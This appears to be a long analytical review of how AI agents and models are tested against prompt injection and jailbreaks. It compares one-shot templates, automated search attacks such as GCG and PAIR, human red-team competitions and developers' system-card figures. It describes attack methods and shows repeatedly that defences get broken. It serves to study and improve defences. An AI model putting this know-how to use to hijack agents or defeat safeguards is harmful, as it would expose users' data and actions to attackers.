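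| Target | 5 steps, 1 try | 5 steps, 50 tries | 250 steps, 1 try | 250 steps, 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 1% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |

On three of the models, 49 extra tries raised the success rate by more than 245 extra steps did, and on Llama 2 the two had the same effect. Combining them raised the rate far more than either did alone. On Llama 2, it rose from zero to 52% with both, but to no more than 4% with either one. Someone who compared a single attempt with a long search using many attempts would attribute the whole increase to the search.

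The budgets in the table aren't equal, though. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one GCG step takes as much computing as 92 responses, so 250 steps take as much as 23,000 responses. On Llama 3.1 8B, repeating the plain request with no attack text succeeded on 46% of requests after 50 responses and 65% after 1,000. A power law through those two figures would reach about 78% at 23,000 responses, almost the same as GCG's 79%. This extrapolation is very rough, but it shows why we can't tell from the 79% alone whether the optimisation was worth the computing it took.

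Beyer and colleagues found that improving the prompt often added little across the five attacks. They drew 50 responses from the prompt at each step and compared the success rate with that of the first prompt. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently improved. On two of the models, AutoDAN started from handwritten templates that already worked well, which left little room to improve. With the same total computing, using less of it to improve the prompt and more to draw responses raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points.

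These results make it plausible that repetition accounts for much of the success of some search attacks, including PAIR. They are weaker evidence about the search used by Nasr and colleagues, because all four targets had 8 billion parameters or fewer and none was an agent. GCG also learns from a model's internal calculations, which an outsider doesn't see. Of the five attacks, PAIR is the closest to Nasr and colleagues' search because its attack model also rewrites the text after reading a reply, but it keeps no database of earlier attempts to build on.

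The e-mail company could run the control itself. Giving a search and a blind attacker 800 queries each per scenario would take up to 320,000 runs of the agent across its 200 scenarios. Stopping both at 200 queries would reduce the maximum to 80,000, but would tend to overstate how much learning helps an attacker who can make all 800, because a search has usually levelled off by 200 queries while a blind attacker may still be breaking new scenarios.

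## How do human red-teamers compare with automated search?

A simple program is far better than any person at finding the tiny changes that fool an image classifier, but people have often been better at attacking language models. Nasr and colleagues describe the automated attacks they knew in 2025 as slow, expensive and routinely outperformed by experts working through trial and error. They therefore ran both a public competition and their own automated search, and compared the results. People did better, though by a smaller margin than the headline figures suggest. Data from the security company Dreadnode seem at first to show that automated attacks do better.

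### Several hundred people against one search

The competition had at least 500 participants and 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks. The agents ran under false model names, and participants didn't know that some of the agents had a defence. A successful attack scored 5,000 points minus its length in tokens. The shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200, which another participant could take over by finding a shorter one. The overall winner got $8,000, and the prizes totalled $20,000.

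The competition and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person broke each of them (100%). The search broke 20 (69%), with up to 800 queries per scenario.

The 100% pools everyone's efforts. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, and usually several hundred people tried. Suppose 300 people attack each scenario and each has an independent 2% chance of breaking it. These are poor attackers, who would break fewer than one of the 29 scenarios on average. But the probability that at least one of them breaks a given scenario is

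$$1-(1-0.02)^{300} = 99.8\%,$$

and the probability that together they break all 29 is 93%. A perfect pooled score is therefore what we would expect from a large crowd of weak attackers as well as from a few brilliant ones.

Nasr and colleagues also report that people needed fewer queries than the automated search, with the best participant using as few as 50. But the query budget seems to apply to each person separately. At 50 queries each, 300 people could have made 15,000 queries on a scenario, almost 19 times the search's limit.

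Comparing the search with individuals is fairer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two people broke fewer than the search. Picking the best of three after seeing the results slightly overstates human performance. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

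The automated search had only one run per scenario, and several runs would probably have broken more. On this evidence, one run of the search was about as good as one committed participant, and several hundred participants together were better than either.

### Broken scenarios with a success rate of 0.0%

Nasr and colleagues state that participants defeated every challenge, but some of the competition's detailed results seem to contradict this. With the MELON defence, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro without extended reasoning was 0.0%. The rate was also 0.0% against GPT-5 on the travel task used to test the Protect AI filter, at both of its reasoning settings, with and without the filter. The researchers don't explain these zeros, but there are at least three ways to reconcile them with the claim.

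The simplest explanation is rounding. These rates are successes divided by submissions, given as percentages to one decimal place, so one success in more than 2,000 submissions would appear as 0.0%. Three hundred people making seven submissions each would exceed that number.

The study also used two definitions of success. On the competition platform, an attack succeeded only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. For the paper's main results, as in the automated tests, the agent only had to complete the attacker's task. If the detailed tables follow the platform's rule, an attack that hijacked the agent but left the user's task unfinished would count in the main results but not in the tables.

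The third possibility is that "challenge" sometimes means a task tried on six models. Participants could then defeat a challenge even if they failed against one of the six. This would not explain the perfect score on the 29 shared scenarios, each of which has a specific model, unless the zeros belong to combinations outside those 29. Rounding seems to me the most likely explanation for MELON, but I can't confirm it without the number of submissions.

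Nasr and colleagues ran each task with and without a defence on six models, for 30 comparisons. The same tables show that attacks succeeded more often with the defence on in 17 of them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Spotlighting raised the success rate from 28.8% to 43.7%, and PromptGuard raised it from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to more than double an attacker's chances. Participants may have learned how to do the task on the undefended agent first, or the defended version may have attracted more skilled people. The scoring also rewarded participants for shortening attacks that already worked, and each shorter version that succeeded raised the rate. We therefore can't judge whether a defence helps from the success rate over submissions in an open competition.

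### Thirteen models, all broken

In a larger competition, only about 3% of attempts succeeded, but thousands of attacks still got through. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on this Gray Swan contest, which CAISI helped to analyse. The contest offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios involved agents that used tools such as e-mail and shopping systems, agents that wrote code, and agents that operated a computer screen. Four scenarios served as a pilot, so the results by model cover the other 37.

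In most scenarios, an attack had to achieve two things. The agent had to take a harmful action, and its final reply had to give the user no hint of it. The most and least resistant models compare as follows:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 12,000 | About 19,600 |
| ASR over attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

Only about 0.5% of the attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those roughly 60 successes broke 35% of its scenarios. Each scenario received about 324 attempts on average. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of the scenarios would have been broken, so the successes must have been concentrated in the weaker scenarios or in those that people attacked most. The other 24 scenarios were not broken, which shows that a crowd doesn't break everything it attacks. Most models faced between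 130 and 160 different people.

These rates depend on what the organisers counted as an attempt. A participant could try an attack, read the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. The organisers counted every try, including the three quarters that nobody submitted. The overall success rate was 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The organisers also removed repeats of the same text against the same model and scenario, so the figures provide little evidence about an attacker who keeps resending one e-mail.

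The secrecy requirement lowered the rates as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the conditions in about 53% of those cases. For Opus 4.5, the reply met the conditions in 24% of such cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its official success rate. The e-mail company would want to know the rate of harmful actions, because a file has been stolen whether or not the agent mentions it afterwards.

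Other conditions favoured the attackers. They could read the whole conversation that preceded their text, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Most models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and the organisers asked providers to turn off their additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to an attacker with a single message, rather than as an estimate of how often attacks succeed against real products.

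### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and tried them on all 13 models and two others. (Three of the original models and one of the new ones couldn't process images, so they faced a slightly smaller set.)

Only 44 of these attacks came from successes against Opus 4.5. They succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same pattern, in which attacks tend to transfer from more robust models to less robust ones but not the other way.

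Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Another possible explanation is that participants could switch between models, so someone may have developed an attack on several easy targets before it worked on Opus 4.5. Such an attack would work on the easy targets again. The organisers acknowledge that this kind of reuse may have inflated the transfer rates.

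*Climbing the Hill* seems to conflict with this pattern, because Yin and colleagues trained an attack model on weak targets and then broke much stronger ones. But their model could write new attacks for each test case, whereas the competition's organisers reused finished texts. A tester who practises on a weak model may therefore gain useful skill without collecting many attacks that work on a strong one. Attacks that already work on a robust model are more useful to an outsider who has only one chance at the real system.

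### When automation came out ahead

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, reached the opposite conclusion from Nasr and colleagues. They work at Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, a free website where visitors solve puzzles by attacking language models. In one puzzle, the visitor has to get a chatbot to reveal a secret string. Visitors can type into a chat window or write a program that sends the messages. The study covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones.

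These success rates are per person per puzzle, and each person made as many attempts as they chose. The success rate per attempt was only 1.97%.

The two groups also made very different numbers of attempts. Mulla and colleagues give an average of 472.5 for automated sessions and 8.0 for manual ones. As averages per session, these can't be right, since 868 automated sessions of that size would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the dataset. They do match the total almost exactly if they are averages for each combination of person and puzzle. On that reading, the results are:

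| | Manual only | Some automation |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of person and puzzle | 6,280 | 347 |
| Share solved | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Average number of attempts | 8.0 | 472.5 |
| Attempts for each puzzle solved | About 17 | About 680 |

People using automation solved more puzzles than people working manually, but they made 59 times as many attempts overall and about 40 times as many per solution. Repetition alone could explain a gap of 22 percentage points, since it produced larger gains in experiments by Hughes and colleagues.

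The way sessions were classified also contributed to this difference. The team first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier on these and other labels, and the number of requests was its most important input. Language models made the final decision on sessions that the classifier had picked out. Someone who typed five messages and gave up would therefore almost certainly count as a manual failure, while a very persistent person was more likely to count as automated.

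Visitors also chose for themselves whether to work by hand or write a program. Those who wrote programs were probably more skilled or more determined than casual visitors, and 41% of all visitors never solved a puzzle. This would make automation look better than it is. Mulla and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction, because people who solve a puzzle by hand in a few minutes have no reason to write a program, so automation gets the harder cases.

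The choice of puzzles doesn't seem to explain the gap. Weighting the manual success rate on each puzzle by the number of people who used automation on it gives an average of about 49%, close to the overall manual rate. Automation helped very little on the puzzle with the lowest success rate per attempt, which accounted for about a quarter of all attempts. About 6% of those who used automation on it succeeded, compared with 4% of those who didn't.

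More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual sessions. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. Mulla and colleagues sensibly recommend combining human ideas with automated testing, but their figures don't show that the combination works best. Many people probably turned to a program only after failing by hand, so the mixed cases may have been harder.

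In this study, "automated" means that a person wrote a program and decided what it should try, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search wrote and revised its attacks without human help. The Dreadnode data suggest that people who use programs persist longer and solve more puzzles, but people could still be better than an autonomous search.

### Half an hour of conversation

An older study gave people a different advantage, the ability to hold a conversation with the model. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), professional red-teamers from Scale AI attacked four defences, all built on the small model Llama 3 8B, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. One red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per request, and a second started afresh if the first only partly succeeded. A reviewer checked apparent successes and could send a request to a third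 person. GPT-4o then made a final check.

The team also ran six automated attacks, including PAIR and GCG, and counted them as succeeding on a request if any of the six did. On the three defences they could test this way, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the six attacks' combined rate. On the fourth, a closed system called CYGNET, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Its developers had reported a success rate of zero for automated attacks, though in a different test.

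All the automated attacks had to work in a single message, while people could send as many as they liked and choose among three temperature settings. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one message. The comparison therefore combines the effects of human skill and a longer conversation, and Li and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that people are better. Separating the two effects would require limiting people to one message or using programs that can hold a conversation, as some, such as STING, now can.

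The rules can't as easily explain why people broke CYGNET more often than RR, another of the defences, even though CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better. The automated results for CYGNET came from its developers, so this comparison isn't exact either. Still, it suggests that a company choosing between two defences could pick the wrong one if it looked only at automated tests.

Human testing was also slow. A single half-hour attempt at each of the 240 requests takes up to 120 hours per defence. In a separate experiment, red-teamers tried to recover biosecurity knowledge from a model that its developers had trained to forget it. They spent 240 hours on 43 questions, more than five hours per question. They beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points, but were less successful than they were against any of the HarmBench defences, perhaps because they had no technical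 training in biosecurity.

### Using people and programs together

For a company testing its own defence, whether human red-teamers or automated search does better on average matters less than whether one finds weaknesses that the other misses. On that point, there is good evidence for using people. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition broke all nine of the shared scenarios that the search had failed to break. A search with a larger budget might have broken some of them too, but a company relying on the search as it was run would have missed them.

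People may also be better at finding new kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies among those their search had used. In the Gray Swan competition, a single participant supplied all 63 versions of one attack. Together, these versions worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The attack may not have been entirely original, since participants knew many published techniques, but it shows why a large competition can be worth running even if most entrants achieve little. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

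A program's main advantage is consistency. It can use the same number of queries on every scenario, keep a complete record, and repeat the test whenever the developers change the defence. People get tired, concentrate on the scenarios that interest them, and learn from one test to the next, so results from a second round with the same people are not directly comparable with those from the first.

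It is less clear whether people would still beat automated search today. Nasr and colleagues said only that human attacks were a valuable addition "at least for now". Their search used a 2025 model with no special training for the task. The attack model in *Climbing the Hill* later broke nearly all of its test cases on GPT-5.6 Luna, but the study did not give people the same test cases. Automated attacks have clearly improved, and the 2025 comparison between one search and one person was already close. A new comparison would need the same scenarios for people and the search, several independent runs of the search, and a separate score for each person after a fixed amount of time.

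The e-mail company can use both methods without waiting for that result. Half an hour of human effort on each of its 200 scenarios would take 100 hours. If it ran a search first and broke 69% of them, as in the 2025 comparison, 62 would be left, which would take one tester 31 hours at the same rate. If the search broke nothing, all 200 would still need a human attacker. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers how the defence works, which should help them use their time better.

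## Does a good one-shot score predict resistance to a persistent attacker?

A one-shot test needs far fewer runs than a search and far less time than a human red-teamer. If its results predicted how a defence would fare against both, a company could run only the one-shot test. In published comparisons, defences that block every one-shot attack tend to be harder to break by search, but search still breaks about half or more of their scenarios.

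### Twelve scores of zero

Nasr and colleagues tried AgentDojo's own template once per scenario on the same 32 combinations of model and defence that they attacked by search. Grouped by one-shot score, the results are:

| ASR of the one-shot template | Combinations | Scenarios broken by search, range | Scenarios broken by search, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 47–89% | 69% |
| 1–6% | 7 | 61–99% | 89% |
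| 15–35% | 13 | 82–100% | 95% |

The one-shot score clearly has some predictive value. In 154 of the 156 possible pairings of a top-row combination with a bottom-row one, the search broke fewer scenarios for the combination that scored 0%. But even for the most resistant of the twelve combinations that scored 0%, the search broke 47% of scenarios.

Much of this connection comes from one model. Eight of the twelve zeros belong to GPT-5 Mini, which blocked the template every time with no added defence, so any defence added to it was almost certain to score 0% too. The filter PromptGuard scored 0% on GPT-5 Mini, but the search broke 75% of scenarios both with and without it. Across the eight GPT-5 Mini combinations, the search result ranged from 47% to 81%, although all eight had the same one-shot score. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections to test defences, reports the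 same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. AgentDojo's template succeeded only 0.3% of the time on that model without any defence, so every defence tested on it looked nearly perfect.

PIGuard and MELON account for the other four zeros, each on Gemini 2.5 Pro and MetaSecAlign. The search broke an average of 77% of scenarios for these four combinations, compared with 94% for the other twelve on the same two models. In these cases, a perfect one-shot score was associated with some protection, though not much.

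A low one-shot score can be very misleading. MetaSecAlign, the version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, had a one-shot ASR of 5%, compared with 35% for Llama. Under search, MetaSecAlign's ASR was 96% and Llama's was 100%.

Other researchers have found similar gaps. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) lists PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign among the strongest defences on static tests, and reports that adaptive attacks against them had success rates of up to 50%.

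### What a clean test does to the odds

Suppose every defence is either sound, meaning that no attack within the attacker's budget works, or breakable. How much a clean one-shot test shows then depends on how often each kind of defence passes it:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{breakable}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{breakable})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{breakable})}.$$

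The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A sound defence always passes, unless the judge makes a mistake. The 32 combinations give a rough estimate of how often a breakable defence passes, because the search broke all of them to a large extent and 12 had scored 0%. The ratio is therefore 1 divided by 12/32, or about 2.7.

If the e-mail company gave its defence a 10% chance of being sound before the test, the odds were 1 to 9. A pass raises them to 2.7 to 9, or a probability of 23%. That more than doubles the chance that the defence is sound, but it is still probably breakable. Someone who started at 50% would end at 73%.

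It may seem that the company could simply run more cases. If a second batch were unrelated to the first, another pass would multiply the odds by 2.7 again and raise the 23% to 44%. After five unrelated batches, the probability would be 94%. But the factor for a second batch is really

$$\frac{1}{P(\text{pass the second}\mid\text{breakable, passed the first})},$$

and for a defence fitted to known attacks the probability in the denominator is close to 1. A filter that recognises the template in the first batch will recognise it in the second. If 95% of the breakable defences that passed one batch would also pass the next, the second pass raises 23% only to 24%.

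If 30% of breakable defences block every attack of this kind, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3, and the original 10% can't rise above 27%, however many cases the company runs. More cases do help to catch defences that let through an occasional template attack. Nasr and colleagues' one-shot test seems to have had about 80 cases, since all the published rates fit that number. A defence that lets through 1% of one-shot attacks would block all of 80 independent cases 45% of the time, but it would almost never block all of 1,000.

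Nasr and colleagues think this kind of fitting is common, because many developers build known attacks into their defences and hope the protection will extend to new ones. The available attack sets are so limited that a defence can easily overfit to them. The researchers also say that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. MetaSecAlign fits that pattern, but in the rest of their results, defences that scored zero generally resisted the search better.

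### How far to trust the 2.7

The estimate depends heavily on which combinations it includes:

| Combinations | Share that scored 0% | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models | 12 of 32 | 2.7 | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini only | 8 of 8 | 1 | 10% |
| The other three models | 4 of 24 | 6 | 40% |

A pass on GPT-5 Mini is no evidence, because everything passes. A company therefore needs its undefended model's score on the same cases to interpret the defended model's score.

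The 32 combinations also come from only four models, one of which is a retrained version of another, and combinations that share a model tend to pass or fail together. The correlation within a model is about 0.6, which makes the 32 combinations roughly as informative as six independent ones. With six, the true pass rate of breakable defences could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 73%, and the 23% could then be anywhere from 13% to 49%. This last range is itself rough, because four models are too few to estimate the correlation well.

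The company also cannot take its prior from the fact that the search broke all 32, because Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent decides its sequence of actions before it reads any outside text. An injection was bound to fail against those designs in most of the chosen scenarios. The researchers point out that such designs work for only some tasks and make the agent less useful. For those tasks, however, a prior well above 10% may be reasonable.

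*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another possible exception. The researchers built an attacking agent that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and tried to extract secrets from a model under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each response before it reached the user, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. The design is probably better evidence of resistance than the attack count, since an attacker can't persuade a fixed program to make an exception. The check can still fail if the model discloses a secret in a form that the program doesn't look for.

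The same reasoning applies to a search that finds no successful attack. *RAISED* (2026) presents a method for training agents to resist injections and reports attacking the resulting defence with the search program PISmith. PISmith never received a signal that distinguished better attempts from worse ones. The paper does not count the failed search as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks. This is right, because such a search would also fail against many breakable defences, so its failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

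### One round and fifteen rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) makes a closer comparison than Nasr and colleagues did, because it changes only the number of rounds and keeps the attacker, scenarios and judge the same. In each of its 21 scenarios, a model does a job, such as reviewing expenses or drafting replies to support tickets, while an attacking model controls part of the input. After each failure the attacker sees the response and tries again, up to 15 times. The defending model remembers nothing from earlier attempts.

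Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, with five attacks for every scenario and pairing, or 945 in all. The share of attacks that had succeeded by each round was:

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

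Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 together blocked all 630 first attempts. By the rule of three, that would put the one-shot success rate below 0.5%. Yet 55 of the same 630 attacks, or 8.7%, succeeded within 15 rounds, and the overall success rate was still rising when the budget ran out.

Jain and colleagues' ICML conference abstract gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds. The abstract and the full paper differ by 13 attacks, which stopped early because the original check recorded a success but don't meet the paper's main criterion. Some might have met it if they had continued.

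The researchers also ran a control that Nasr and colleagues' study lacked, to separate learning from repetition. On three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the responses succeeded in 13 of 36 attacks. An attacker also limited to 15 attempts, but with no memory of them, succeeded in none. This is good evidence that learning mattered, although the experiment was small and 11 of the 13 successes came from one attacking model, Opus 4.6. A model with no memory may also keep writing much the same thing, so one that deliberately varied its attempts could have done better.

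### Which model is safest depends on the scenario

The averages in *Adaptive Adversaries* make Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 look much alike, and the gap between them is well within chance. Their weaknesses are different. In one scenario, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context and has to keep it private. In another, a model deciding which papers a conference should accept receives an author's reply that contains forged reviewer scores. Jain and colleagues repeated both with 60 attacks on each model:

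| Scenario | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep another user's password private | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Ignore forged reviewer scores | 0% | 2% | 43% |

A company choosing a model would rank Opus 4.6 last for the first job and first for the second. The researchers picked these scenarios because the initial results showed large differences, so the scenarios aren't typical. But the differences persisted in the new data.

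Kendall's W measures how similar the rankings of the three models are across the 21 scenarios. It is 1 if the ranking is the same in every scenario, and would average about 0.05 here if the rankings were random. The paper reports 0.13, and the earlier abstract reported 0.21. Some of the variation in rankings must be noise, because each model faced only 15 attacks per scenario and no attack succeeded in six of the scenarios.

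A defence can also work against some attacks and not others. The researchers added a paragraph telling the model to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Across six scenarios, this cut the attack success rate from 41% to 26%. The added paragraph stopped all the attacks with forged reviewer scores, which had succeeded in 13 of 45 cases, but the password attacks succeeded in 18 of 45 cases with or without it.

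Static and adaptive tests can also rank two defences in opposite orders. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods, ACT and BCT. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better on the static tests. But when the researchers trained an attack model against each version, the attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

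### Cisco's test of fifteen models

The largest recent comparison comes from Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary safety scores are inadequate. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models in two ways. In the single-turn test, each model received the same 2,006 prompts, one message at a time. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt over the course of a conversation. The results included:

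| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Cisco concludes that a single-turn score is not a reliable proxy for resistance to an attacker who adapts, but the results support a slightly weaker claim. The five Claude models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had single-turn rates below 5%, and none went above 25% in the multi-turn test. The models with single-turn rates of 18% or more had multi-turn rates anywhere from 8% to 88%. A low single-turn rate was therefore some evidence of resistance to a persistent attacker, but a high one was little guide to the multi-turn rate. Small differences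 between the low rates did not predict multi-turn results. GPT-5.4's single-turn rate was within the range of the Claude models, but its multi-turn rate was well above theirs.

The three Amazon models did much better in the multi-turn test, which is odd because an attacker who can send several messages can always stop after one. With the same goals and opening prompts, a longer conversation can't reduce the chance of eventually succeeding, so the tests must have differed in some other way. Conley and Chang don't say that the two tests had the same goals, and they sort the results by different categories. They also chose some of the single-turn prompts for their high success rates, so the multi-turn attacks may have started from weaker material. *AutoDojo* shows a similar reversal. Its attacks sometimes do worse than the static template against weak defences because its rules forbid reusing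 any of the injections it starts from.

Cisco's counting method may also contribute. The multi-turn figures are rates per attack, with about five attacks per conversation, so they don't show how often an attacker succeeded at least once in a conversation. For GPT-5.4, the share of conversations with at least one success could be from about 25%, if the attacks in each conversation always succeed or fail together, to about 74%, if they are independent. Later attacks may also succeed less often because the model can see the earlier ones. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model remember previous rounds, without changing the attacker's instructions, the success rate fell from 57% to 31%.

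These differences between the tests could affect the other models' results too, so GPT-5.4's ninefold rise may not be due to persistence alone. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), Cisco's earlier study of eight open models, also compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Its multi-turn success rates were two to ten times its single-turn rates, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

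The two Grok results allow a cleaner comparison because the same model was tested on the same pair of tests with reasoning on and off. Switching reasoning on lowered the single-turn rate by 10 percentage points and the multi-turn rate by 45. The single-turn test correctly showed which setting was safer, but it greatly understated how much safer that setting was against an attacker who keeps talking.

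## What do AI developers report about success over repeated attempts?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the results of attacks on their own models in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new release. Anthropic usually gives a per-attempt success rate and a second rate for a larger number of attempts. OpenAI does something similar for jailbreaks, but for its own prompt injection tests it gives only an average over all attempts. These percentages are easy to confuse, and journalists have attributed one of them to the wrong test.

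### Where the 63% for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack got past the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The article attributes these figures to a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat lists the 4.7% as a coding result.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports a coding test in which attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with 1 attempt and 10.0% with 200. Those rates are for extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Without it, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. The card's only test with 1, 10 and 100 attempts was Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. It replays attacks that human red-teamers developed against many models, and Gray Swan chose the ones that had worked on several. The description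 of the test mentions no added safeguards.

The card contains two sets of ART results, one for indirect prompt injection only and one that adds jailbreaks and direct injections, where the user is the attacker. The 63.0% probably belongs to the combined set. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports a rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts at indirect injection alone. Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected some grading errors by then, so the type of attack may not account for the whole difference. The 16.5% is still more relevant to the e-mail company, whose attacker is an outsider.

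### Are the attempts equal and independent?

If every attempt at every scenario had a 4.7% chance of success, the formula for ASR@k would give 38% at 10 attempts and 99% at 100. The reported rate at 10 attempts is close to this, at 33.6%, but the rate at 100 is far lower, at 63.0%.

A simple mixture fits much better. If attacks had a 7.5% chance of success per attempt in 63% of scenarios and never worked in the other 37%, the success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Three figures can't prove that the scenarios divide so neatly, but they suggest that there is a large group in which attacks hardly ever succeed. Even a beta distribution of per-attempt success chances, matched to the first two figures, would predict about 85% at 100 attempts.

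The attack pool could explain this resistant group. If no attack in the pool works on a scenario, replaying the pool won't break it, however many attempts the tester allows. The 63% may therefore be close to the limit of what this pool can do, and an attacker who writes new attacks might exceed it.

Anthropic's later cards allow the same check on other tests. Many of these tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human ideas. In the computer-use tests, the agent operates a computer through its graphical interface. The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, or IPI, replaced ART in Anthropic's card for Opus 5. It replays 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios and builds on the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. All results below except those for ART used extended thinking.

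| Model and test | Attacks | Added safeguards | ASR per attempt | Expected ASR over scenarios if all attempts were equal | Reported ASR over scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | Replayed from a pool | None mentioned | 4.7% | 99% at 100 attempts | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | Shade, optimised against Claude | Off | 17.8% | Nearly 100% at 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | Same | On | 9.7% | Nearly 100% at 200 | 57.1% |
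| Opus 4.8, coding | Shade, trained on older models | Off | 7.03% | Nearly 100% at 200 | 57.5% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI | Replayed from a pool | Off | 0.5% | 7% at 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, IPI | Replayed from a pool | Off | 0.2% | 3% at 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | Shade, trained on older models | Off | 0.56% | 67% at 200 | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | Same | On | 0.18% | 30% at 200 | 10.0% |
| Opus 5, computer use | Shade, optimised on the test scenarios | Off | 0.54% | 66% at 200 | 7.1% |
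| Opus 5, browser | Written by people, against Opus 4.7 | Off | 3.70% | 31% at 10 | 8.5% |

Every reported rate is below the expected one. The gap is small on IPI, partly because the gap has only 15 attempts over which to grow. Rounding also matters there, since a true rate of 0.15% would appear as 0.2% and would give an expected rate of about 2.2% at 15 attempts.

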